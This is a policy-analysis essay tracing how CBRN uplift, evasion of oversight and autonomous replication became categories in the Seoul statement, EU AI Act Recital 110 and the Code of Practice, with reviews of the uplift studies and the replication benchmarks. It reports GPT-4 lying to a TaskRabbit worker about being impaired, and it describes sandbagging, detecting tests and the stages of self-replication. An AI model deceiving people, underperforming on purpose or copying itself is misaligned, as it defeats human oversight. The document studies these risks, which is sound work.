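# How AI risk categories move from research into law: CBRN uplift, evasion of oversight and autonomous replication

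## The three risk categories and the documents that carry them

In AI governance, a risk category is a class of danger from AI models that a document names as something to assess or control. Three categories have moved unusually quickly from research into policy and law: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, evasion of human oversight, and autonomous replication. In 2023 they mainly concerned researchers and people who test advanced models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union included versions of all three in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The EU's AI Act mentions them in its preamble, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes them in more detail, and some American states have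 since passed laws with related language.

In the European texts, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the models behind today's chatbots. A systemic risk, under the definition that applies to Article 55 of the Act, is a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

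### The categories

CBRN uplift is the added ability a person gains from an AI model to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with what the same person could do without it. For example, a beginner baking a wedding cake from a cookbook will probably fail, but he may manage it with a professional baker on the telephone who asks what the batter looks like and works out what went wrong. The uplift is the difference the call makes, which is different from how much the baker knows.

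Evasion of oversight means that a model acts so that the people responsible for it cannot see, correct or stop what it does. For example, a model could detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras does something similar, because the camera's photographs are accurate but give a misleading picture of how he drives.

Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human approval. Both parts of the definition matter, because a copied file does nothing unless a computer runs it. Early papers add "and adaptation", meaning that the model also adjusts to obstacles and changed conditions, and the ministers in Seoul kept the longer phrase.

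Weapons uplift requires a person to misuse the model, whereas the other two categories concern what the model itself does, so drafters have tended to group evasion and replication together. The Seoul ministers treated replication as one way of evading oversight, and the Code of Practice places both under "loss of control", its term for people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

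### Capability, propensity and the tests for them

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. Capability matters most for weapons uplift, because the wrongdoer supplies the intention. Both matter for evasion and replication, because a model that could copy itself but never tries is a different problem from one that tries and fails. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit referred to a model's "capability" when discussing weapons and its "capability or propensity" when discussing oversight.

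The European Commission's Code lists fourteen capabilities and, separately, ten propensities. It classes evading oversight and self-replication as capabilities, and harmful resistance to goal modification as a propensity. A company that signs the Code must define its risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may also use propensities. This is probably a concession to what testers can measure, and it means that a signatory can meet the requirement for tiers without setting one for what its model tends to do.

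A model evaluation is a structured test of either. It may be a set of exam questions, a practical task in an isolated computer environment, or "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to perform such evaluations, including adversarial testing. The Code adds that other teams should be able to reproduce the results and that the results should hold outside the test environment.

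Tests of capability and tests of propensity go wrong in different ways. A model's failure on a capability test is informative only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed, with good prompts, tools and enough computing time, which the Code calls elicitation. The model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Propensity, or how a model tends to behave, is even harder to measure. A hundred runs without bad behavior show only how the model behaved in those runs, and they are weaker evidence if it could tell the test from ordinary use.

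Uplift needs a further ingredient, a baseline. One way to measure it is a human uplift study, which gives one group of people the model and a comparable group something else:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate at the baseline

Suppose 40 of 100 volunteers complete a harmless laboratory exercise with a model's help. If 35 of 100 complete it with an ordinary internet search, the uplift is 5 percentage points. If the comparison group has no internet and only 10 of 100 succeed, the uplift is 30 points, even though the model's users performed the same. A claim of uplift therefore means little unless we know who the users were and what the comparison group had to work with. A high score on a chemistry exam does not establish uplift either, because the same knowledge may be available in a library. The Code's phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" implies a comparison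 but does not specify the baseline.

### Seven kinds of document

The same sentence about replication can be an opinion in one document and part of a legal duty in another. The table lists the documents from weakest legal force to strongest.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Researchers in universities, companies and institutes | Nobody | Nothing in law |
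| Scientific assessment | A panel of experts, often at the request of governments | Nobody | Nothing in law; officials may have to explain why they disagree |
| Company commitment | The company, sometimes at a government's urging | The company, by its own word | Bad publicity and perhaps a push for legislation |
| Ministerial statement | Ministers and their officials | The governments that join it, politically | Diplomatic embarrassment |
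| Recital (EU law) | The EU's legislators | Nobody by itself | Nothing directly, though a company may misread its duties |
| Code of practice (AI Act) | Independent experts whom the Commission's AI Office appoints | Companies that choose to sign | The company has to prove compliance with the Act in another way |
| Article of a statute | The legislature | Everyone the article covers | Fines or other sanctions |

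The order of the first four is loose, since none of them normally creates a duty that a court would enforce. Company commitments are the easiest to overrate, because governments often ask for them and announce them. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK Government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park that November. In its later *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, it described the commitments from Bletchley and Seoul as voluntary and promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that build the most powerful systems. The Seoul ministers' own text is no firmer. It uses the verbs "recognize", "affirm" and "encourage", and has no clause on ratification, inspection or penalties.

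A recital is a numbered explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law. It imposes no duty, but it can affect a case because judges use recitals to work out the purpose of an ambiguous article. The EU's Court of Justice did this in *Ziolkowski* (2011) with the directive on citizens' right to live in other member states. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't mention weapons, oversight or replication. *Recital 110* lists these among the risks that "international approaches" had identified.

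The Code of Practice sits between them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants. The European Commission says in its published answers that the Code "does not impose obligations", but the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The regulator then checks mainly whether a signatory follows the Code, while a company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means", in the words of Article 55. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists 21 full signatories, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The drafters stated at the outset that even full adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

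Only the Act's articles carry their own penalties. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the company made under a code of practice, so the code can affect a fine even though it is voluntary. The Commission also issues guidelines on how it reads the Act, but says that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

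### Four dates, lag and distortion

The phrase "became law" may refer to any of four dates. A risk category is named when an official text first states it and adopted when the legislature passes a law that covers it. That law is applicable once companies must comply and enforceable once an authority can punish those that do not.

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied to new models from 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine providers of these models began on 2 August 2026, so for the first year it could not back the duties with a fine.

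Entry into force is a fifth date, and it causes most of the confusion. It is when a law begins to exist as law, whether or not its duties apply yet. The European Commission gives 1 August 2024 for the AI Act. But Agence Europe, in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* (2025), reported that the Act came into force a year later, on the day the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The law firm Kennedys wrote that the chapter on these models entered into force in August 2025 and would apply from August 2026, so a company that relied on this would have started complying a year late.

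Lag is the time between a category's first statement in research and one of the four legal stages. Each category therefore has several lags. A lag figure is nearly useless without its end point, because more than 26 months separate the Council's vote on the AI Act from the first day the Commission could impose a fine.

Distortion is a difference between how researchers define or measure a category and how a legal text states it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two definitions of loss of control that differ in this way. In the Code, it means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it means systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining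 control". A model that resists shutdown for an afternoon until an engineer cuts the power arguably meets the first definition but clearly falls short of the second.

This kind of gap may be deliberate, since drafters may want a broader definition than scientists use so that duties begin before the worst has happened. Distortion is also hard to measure because researchers disagree about what "loss of control" means. Barrett and colleagues point out that some mean a sudden breakout from a developer's laboratory, while others mean a very gradual loss of human influence as societies come to depend more on AI. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, complains that policymakers have to act on the term without a shared understanding of it. Anyone who claims that a legal text distorts the research therefore has to specify which research definition it departs from.

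### Two streams of wording

The wording of the categories reached the European texts from two parallel sources, companies and scientists. The companies' wording began with the commitments that leading American developers gave the White House in July 2023, while the scientists' wording came from joint statements that preceded the ministers' statement in Seoul. The Seoul statement came too late to shape the AI Act. Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, the European Parliament voted for it in March 2024, and the Council gave final approval one day before the ministers issued their statement. Work on the Code of Practice began in July 2024, after the Seoul summit, and its drafters could draw on both sources because they chose their list of risks "taking into account international approaches".

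## Testing whether the evidence supports a category

A drafter who borrows wording from the companies or the scientists also relies on the evidence behind it, which may be weak. For each category, the drafter can ask whether researchers have argued that the danger could arise, measured it in tests, or observed it in use. An engineer could likewise argue from the drawings that a footbridge will sway in a strong wind, measure the sway of a scale model in a wind tunnel, or observe it on the finished bridge. A council could reasonably order an inspection based on the drawings alone, but it would want more evidence before closing the bridge.

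Similarly, a law on AI needs less evidence to impose a duty to look for a danger than a duty to withhold a product. The evidence can also support one part of a category better than another. For example, researchers may have measured what a model can do but have only arguments about what it tends to do, or they may have measured how much it helps with a written plan but know little about how much it helps with laboratory work.

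### Autonomous replication

The argument for treating autonomous replication as a risk came before any evidence that a model could do it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a March 2023 account of the model's risks, briefly sets out the argument and calls the risk speculative. Whatever goal a system pursues, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more money and computing power. A capable planner therefore has a reason to acquire these resources and avoid shutdown, and copying itself to other computers would help with both. The argument is weakest when applied to actual models, since a model trained to answer questions may not pursue any goal for long enough for the reasoning to hold.

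The company nevertheless gave an outside tester, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

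ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself, although it completed some of the steps involved. When the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test designed to block automated users, the worker asked whether the model was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

This negative result is weaker than it looks, because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to repeat the work on the final model, with its own fine-tuning. In March 2023, the category rested on an argument about future models and a preliminary test that the current model had failed.

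Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed "self-proliferation" among nine dangerous capabilities, alongside weapons acquisition and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. The paper's definition of self-proliferation includes breaking out of the local computer environment, earning revenue, buying computing power and operating many other AI systems, as well as copying. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may partly explain why the companies' wording resembles the scientists'.

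Shevlane and colleagues were arguing for tests more than reporting them. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it applies them harmfully of its own accord. Testers can therefore raise the alarm without demonstrating a propensity for harm, which is sensible when they can't measure propensity well. But anyone writing a law based on the paper's list of capabilities should know that an entry is not a finding that any model would use that capability.

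In December 2023 evaluators published a set of tasks to test for what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. They advised assessors to consider the most powerful agent that anyone might build from a model, allowing for later fine-tuning and better supporting software. They also defined the ability as a matter of degree, which is awkward for lawyers because a statute covering models that "can" replicate has to specify how much ability is enough.

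The most useful later figures are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's RepliBench benchmark breaks replication into stages: obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. Across 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent.

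That steep rise was only on component tasks, which are simplified versions of real actions. The models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled with copying themselves and keeping the copies running. In the real world, a model would have to complete several of these tasks in a row without anyone noticing, and the UK AI Security Institute judged that the models of the time were unlikely to succeed.

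A little arithmetic shows why the sequence matters. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of completing all four would be

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. The true figure could be lower, since the later stages are harder and a failed attempt may alert someone. It could also be higher, since a model might try again. Nobody can turn a component score into a probability of replication, and it would be a mistake for the authors of a recital to try.

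The institute describes self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt to do so, but its benchmark tests whether models can carry out tasks that testers set. The 60 per cent figure therefore measures capability rather than propensity. The institute reported no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously. Its findings cover models released up to October 2025 and may not apply to later ones.

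The report's executive summary reduces the result to a rise "from 5% to 60%" on self-replication evaluations, so an official who read no further would miss both the 11 evaluations out of 20 and the simplified tasks. The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is more careful and warns that the findings are not an assessment of real-world risks today.

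### CBRN uplift

There is more evidence for weapons uplift than for the other two categories, but it is harder to interpret. Most of the controlled studies concern biology, so a law that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one phrase extends evidence about biology to three other fields.

In an early comparison described in OpenAI's 2023 account of GPT-4, experts put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with the model, sometimes by several hours, without losing accuracy, but found that its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. Saving an expert a few hours is a kind of uplift, but much less than enabling a beginner to do something they otherwise couldn't.

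Two studies from January 2024 introduced proper comparison groups. One, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In it, 15 teams of three researchers played attackers. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eleven also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility.

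The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3, where an ordinary average would give 5, so a high score on one side can't make up for a very low score on the other. On this measure they found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, gives the p-value as 0.64. Roughly, if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 times in 100.

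The comparison group had only four teams, however, so one unusually good team could have moved the average a lot. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful for an attack. Walsh (2024), discussing the limits of such studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the RAND team's conclusion without these qualifications, as "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", which a study of fifteen teams can't establish.

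OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested more people on a narrower task. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on average and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. The gap between experts and students is hard to interpret because only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

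Neither study found a statistically significant difference, but the two teams drew different conclusions. RAND's researchers concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models' abilities. OpenAI concluded that its model might help experts find information, and added that with 100 participants it could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI's interpretation is sounder, because a small study can miss a real difference.

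Studies with newer models have since found much larger effects, at least on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

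The UK AI Security Institute found something similar when it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54 per cent of the model group did, or 2.7 times the rate.

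### The laboratory trial of 2025

People who can write instructions may not be able to follow them, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

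The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as their main measure. Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

The group with access to the models succeeded slightly less often than the group without, but two more successes with the models would have reversed the order. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

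So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and outside forecasters had expected 12 and 27 per cent. In the internet group, only 6.6 per cent succeeded, or five people. Doubling the odds of success would have raised that to about 12.3 per cent, or nine or ten people, and the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting such an effect.

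The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some positive effect. (The interval above for the whole core sequence happens to have the same upper end.) The estimate is informative but weaker than the main result, because the researchers designed this analysis after the low completion rates had become a problem.

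Other results also support this. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Getting further before failing may count as uplift if the legal test is whether a model lowers barriers to entry, but not if the test is whether more people can produce a virus.

The trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out. It does make it implausible that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since 73 of the 77 people with models did not finish. It also helps explain why the laboratory results differ from those on screen. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because someone learning to handle cells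 needs to see it done. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that in its own studies the novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. The institute has not published enough detail to settle the disagreement.

The result is also limited to the date in the title. GPT-5 became available to participants only for the last two weeks or so, and developers have released stronger models since. Beginners will probably also get better at using them. However, participants had an advantage over ordinary customers because no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) restricted them. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to manage. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the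 worst case. Two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although the funders had no authority over the design.

### Developers' thresholds

Developers had to choose safeguards before the trial's results were available. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models, though it said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

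The earlier evidence from Anthropic's models was mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that a 2024 trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3, and that a 2025 laboratory study with 8 people found no evidence of uplift. A controlled trial of the next generation gave uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without Opus 4's stricter safeguards. These ratios do not contradict the later laboratory trial, because both fall within its interval of 0.24 to 2.62 and the two trials measured different outcomes.

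A precautionary decision reverses the usual burden of proof, because the company acts when it can't rule out uplift. A drafter who cites such decisions as proof that models already help people make weapons has misread them. They are better evidence that companies did not feel able to say their models were safe, despite having the best access to them and a commercial reason to find them safe.

### Evasion of oversight

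Evasion of oversight is the hardest of the three categories to test. Evaluators look for abilities a model would need to evade oversight, such as telling a test from ordinary use, and for tendencies that would lead it to use them. Shevlane and colleagues suggest checking whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems against human interests.

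There is direct evidence for one of these abilities. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that some models can sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test, when told to. When it published its findings in December 2025, researchers had not detected a model doing so unprompted during a testing run. As with replication, the institute had measured the capability but had not observed a propensity to use it.

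The missing observation is hard to interpret because a model that successfully hid its abilities would leave the same record as one that lacked them. The institute has tried methods for telling the two apart, but they were less accurate on a more complex task, probably because honest mistakes can look like deliberate ones.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a model deliberately fails in 10 of 1,000 test runs, and a detector catches 8 of these but also flags 5 per cent of the other 990. It will raise about 58 alarms, of which about 50 are false. An evaluator therefore can't treat every alarm as a deliberate failure, but ignoring the detector would mean missing the eight real ones it caught.

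One reason to include evasion of oversight in a law, even with evidence this thin, is that a duty to assess it also protects the assessments of weapons and replication. The figures for those two categories come from tests run on the assumption that the model is doing its best. If models learned to underperform, those figures would be too low by an unknown amount.

### How much proof to ask for

People who want proof of marginal risk before legislating ask what a model adds to the means a determined person already has. If a library or search engine would serve that person equally well, they argue, restricting the model prevents nothing and hinders the many biologists who use it legitimately. RAND's findings fit this argument, since Mouton and colleagues thought the troubling answers they saw generally mirrored information on the internet. OpenAI applied the same principle in its own study,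 measuring what GPT-4 added to existing resources. The principle is hard to fault as a way of measuring risk, because without a baseline, a law against "helping" with weapons could cover a chemistry textbook.

The principle is harder to apply to the other two categories. For replication, the obvious comparison is ordinary malicious software, which has copied itself between computers since at least the Morris worm of 1988. The marginal risk would then be whatever a model adds by earning money and adapting to obstacles, but RepliBench does not compare models with a worm. For evasion of oversight, it is unclear what the baseline would be.

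In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to requiring proof of a risk before regulating it. They accept that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that setting the standard too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that calls for more evidence helped delay action and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

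The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not that it is one in the case of AI. Tobacco had already killed a great many people by 1965, whereas the evidence on AI and weapons consists mostly of experiments. Casper and colleagues also propose that the first aim of regulation should be to find, study and debate the risks, and they set out 15 goals for governments that would help produce the missing evidence. This proposal is stronger than the analogy because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance how the studies will turn out.

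If a law took effect only after a study had found statistically significant uplift, the laboratory trial would not have triggered it. By the researchers' calculation, the trial would probably not have triggered it even if models had doubled the odds of success. Such a rule would also encourage small studies, which are the least likely to detect an effect. The opposite rule, treating a danger as real until someone disproves it, is no better, because no trial of affordable size could rule out a modest effect on a rare event.

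The two sides disagree less once they say which duty they mean. Evidence from tests of components, together with a serious argument, seems enough to justify making a company run further tests and report them. It is not obviously enough to justify keeping a model off the market, where a mistake would do much more harm, partly to people who would have used the model well. Those who want marginal risk demonstrated first have their strongest case against this second duty.

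Mouton and colleagues observed that much of the expertise for assessing these threats lies inside the companies that build the models. If a legislature waits for proof without requiring anyone to test, it depends on those companies to volunteer the evidence.

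## Borrowing an existing list: from the White House commitments to the EU recital

The quickest way to describe a danger in a law is to borrow wording that others have already agreed on. The drafters of the EU's AI Act did this in Recital 110, which lists risks that general-purpose AI models could pose. Its wording on weapons and replication comes from a code of conduct that the G7, a group of large industrial economies, published in October 2023. The G7 had taken much of its list from promises that American AI companies made at the White House that July. The recital's drafters attributed the list only to "international approaches", so readers have to compare the texts to trace the wording.

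### Tracing a phrase to its source

Two texts can share an idea without sharing a source. President Biden's executive order on AI appeared on the same day as the G7 code and also dealt with models that make weapons easier to obtain, but in different words. A long run of identical words is better evidence of copying, unless it is a stock phrase like "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear". A shared mistake is better evidence still, because two writers are unlikely to make the same one independently. Editors of ancient texts use shared errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied.

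The comparison has to use official copies, because websites that reprint a declaration or a law sometimes introduce errors or silently correct those in the original. Dates usually show who copied whom. Drafts are also useful, since two texts may share a mistake because both were copied from a third, and a dated draft narrows down when a phrase was added.

### The three texts side by side

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, of 21 July 2023, contains eight voluntary commitments. In the first, companies promised to red-team new models and to give "significant attention" to five subjects, including weapons and self-replication. The promise covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not require companies to test GPT-4, Claude 2 or their other existing products. The Biden administration also announced in the document that it would work with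 allies on an international code of conduct.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed just over three months later, on 30 October (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). The code is also voluntary, and asks developers to "devote attention" to seven kinds of risk when they design their tests. On the same day the leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which has almost the same eleven headings but no list of risks, so only the code, of the two, could have supplied the recital's wording.

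The table compares the three lists, with exact wording in quotation marks.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110, in the European Commission's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the request | "significant attention" | "devote attention", "as appropriate" | "the need to pay attention" |
| Kinds of weapon | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | As in the G7 code |
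| Whose barriers fall | Not stated | "including for non-state actors" | Not stated |
| Stages of weapons work | "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | As in the G7 code |
| Cyber capabilities | "the ways in which systems can aid vulnerability discovery" | "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery" | "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" |
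| Note on defensive uses | Present | Present | Absent |
| Tool use | "the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "interfere with critical infrastructure" | As in the G7 code |
| Replication | "make copies of themselves" | Adds "training other models" | As in the G7 code |
| Harm to society | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of law, disinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic values | Omits breaches of law |
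| Chain reactions | Absent | Present | As in the G7 code |
| Misuse and control | Absent | Absent | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" |

The G7 borrowed most clearly from the White House in the item on cyber capabilities. It kept 37 of the White House version's 38 words in the same order, changed "aid" to "enable" and added "offensive" at the start.

The White House text has a comma after "design", but the G7 code and the recital do not, which is the smallest piece of evidence linking the two. The comma is missing from both the official PDF of the G7 code and the copy on the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* page, so the omission is not one website's typing error. It would not prove a link by itself, since a drafter could conceivably have meant "design acquisition", or getting hold of a design. But the recital also has all 31 words of the G7's item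 on chain reactions, which two people are very unlikely to have written independently. Those words include the odd phrase "an entire domain activity", which was probably meant to be "domain of activity".

The recital's item on cyber capabilities contains a grammatical mistake that the G7's does not. It appears to be the G7 wording put into the passive. "The ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery" should have become "the ways in which vulnerability discovery can be enabled", but "which" was dropped. The verb "enable" suggests that the G7 text was the source, because the companies' version has "aid".

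The same editing job would explain several other changes. The AI Act treats models and systems separately. *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, gives ChatGPT as an example of a system and GPT-4 as the model underneath. Recital 110 is about models, whereas the G7 mostly wrote about systems, and wherever the G7's list uses "systems" in this sense, the recital omits the word. "Advanced AI systems can lower barriers to entry" became "barriers to entry can be lowered", "system interaction" became "interaction", and "advanced AI systems or models" became "models". The only "systems" left in the list are the physical ones that a model might control. Someone removing "systems" throughout the G7 text could easily have removed one word too many.

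### Changes of substance

The G7 added nuclear risk to the biological, chemical and radiological risks on the companies' list. It gave no reason, and may only have wanted to complete the abbreviation CBRN. No item in any of the three lists has a citation to a study, so the addition widened the category without any visible change in the evidence.

The G7 list also mentioned "non-state actors", but the recital's drafters removed the phrase, which was the list's only hint about whose abilities to measure. Uplift depends on who is using the model. A state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a chatbot's advice, while a small group might gain more.

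Removing the reference to non-state actors also changed the meaning of "including". In the G7 code, the word introduces those actors. In the recital, it introduces weapons, so the item now covers lower barriers to entry "including for weapons development". Read literally, weapons are only one example, and a model that made ordinary industrial chemistry easier would also count. The missing comma between "design" and "acquisition" narrows the item. The companies' list covered acquiring a weapon, but "design acquisition" covers only acquiring a design, so helping someone buy a finished chemical weapon would fall outside those words unless it counted as "development" or "use". A court would probably ignore both oddities and look at the purpose, but the Act exists in all the EU's official languages, so translators had to decide what the English meant.

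The recital omits the G7 code's note on defensive uses. The companies and the G7 had both acknowledged that the ability to find weaknesses in software may be worth having in a model, since the software's owner can use it to repair them. Without the note, the recital presents the ability only as a danger. The word "offensive" partly distinguishes attack from defense, but a model finds flaws in the same way for both purposes.

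The G7 made two changes to the replication item, including the addition of "training other models", and the recital's drafters kept both. Developers routinely use one model's output to train another, so the added words cover ordinary work as well as a model that trains a successor on its own initiative. None of the lists limits replication to copying without human approval.

The other change was from "capacity" to "risk". The companies had promised to examine "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves", which a tester can look for without assuming that it exists or does harm. The G7 wrote of "risks from models of making copies of themselves", and the recital then reported that international approaches had "identified the need to pay attention" to such risks. In less than five months, a list of things to test for had become a list of recognised risks, although ARC's test of GPT-4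 had found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

The G7's items on weapons and replication came from the White House list, so its wording was less of an independent judgement on the science than some readers thought. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, called it a "tacit endorsement" of the controversial view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. Anyone who cites the White House, the G7 and the EU as three separate recognitions of a risk is likewise largely counting one list three times.

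### The phrase from Bletchley

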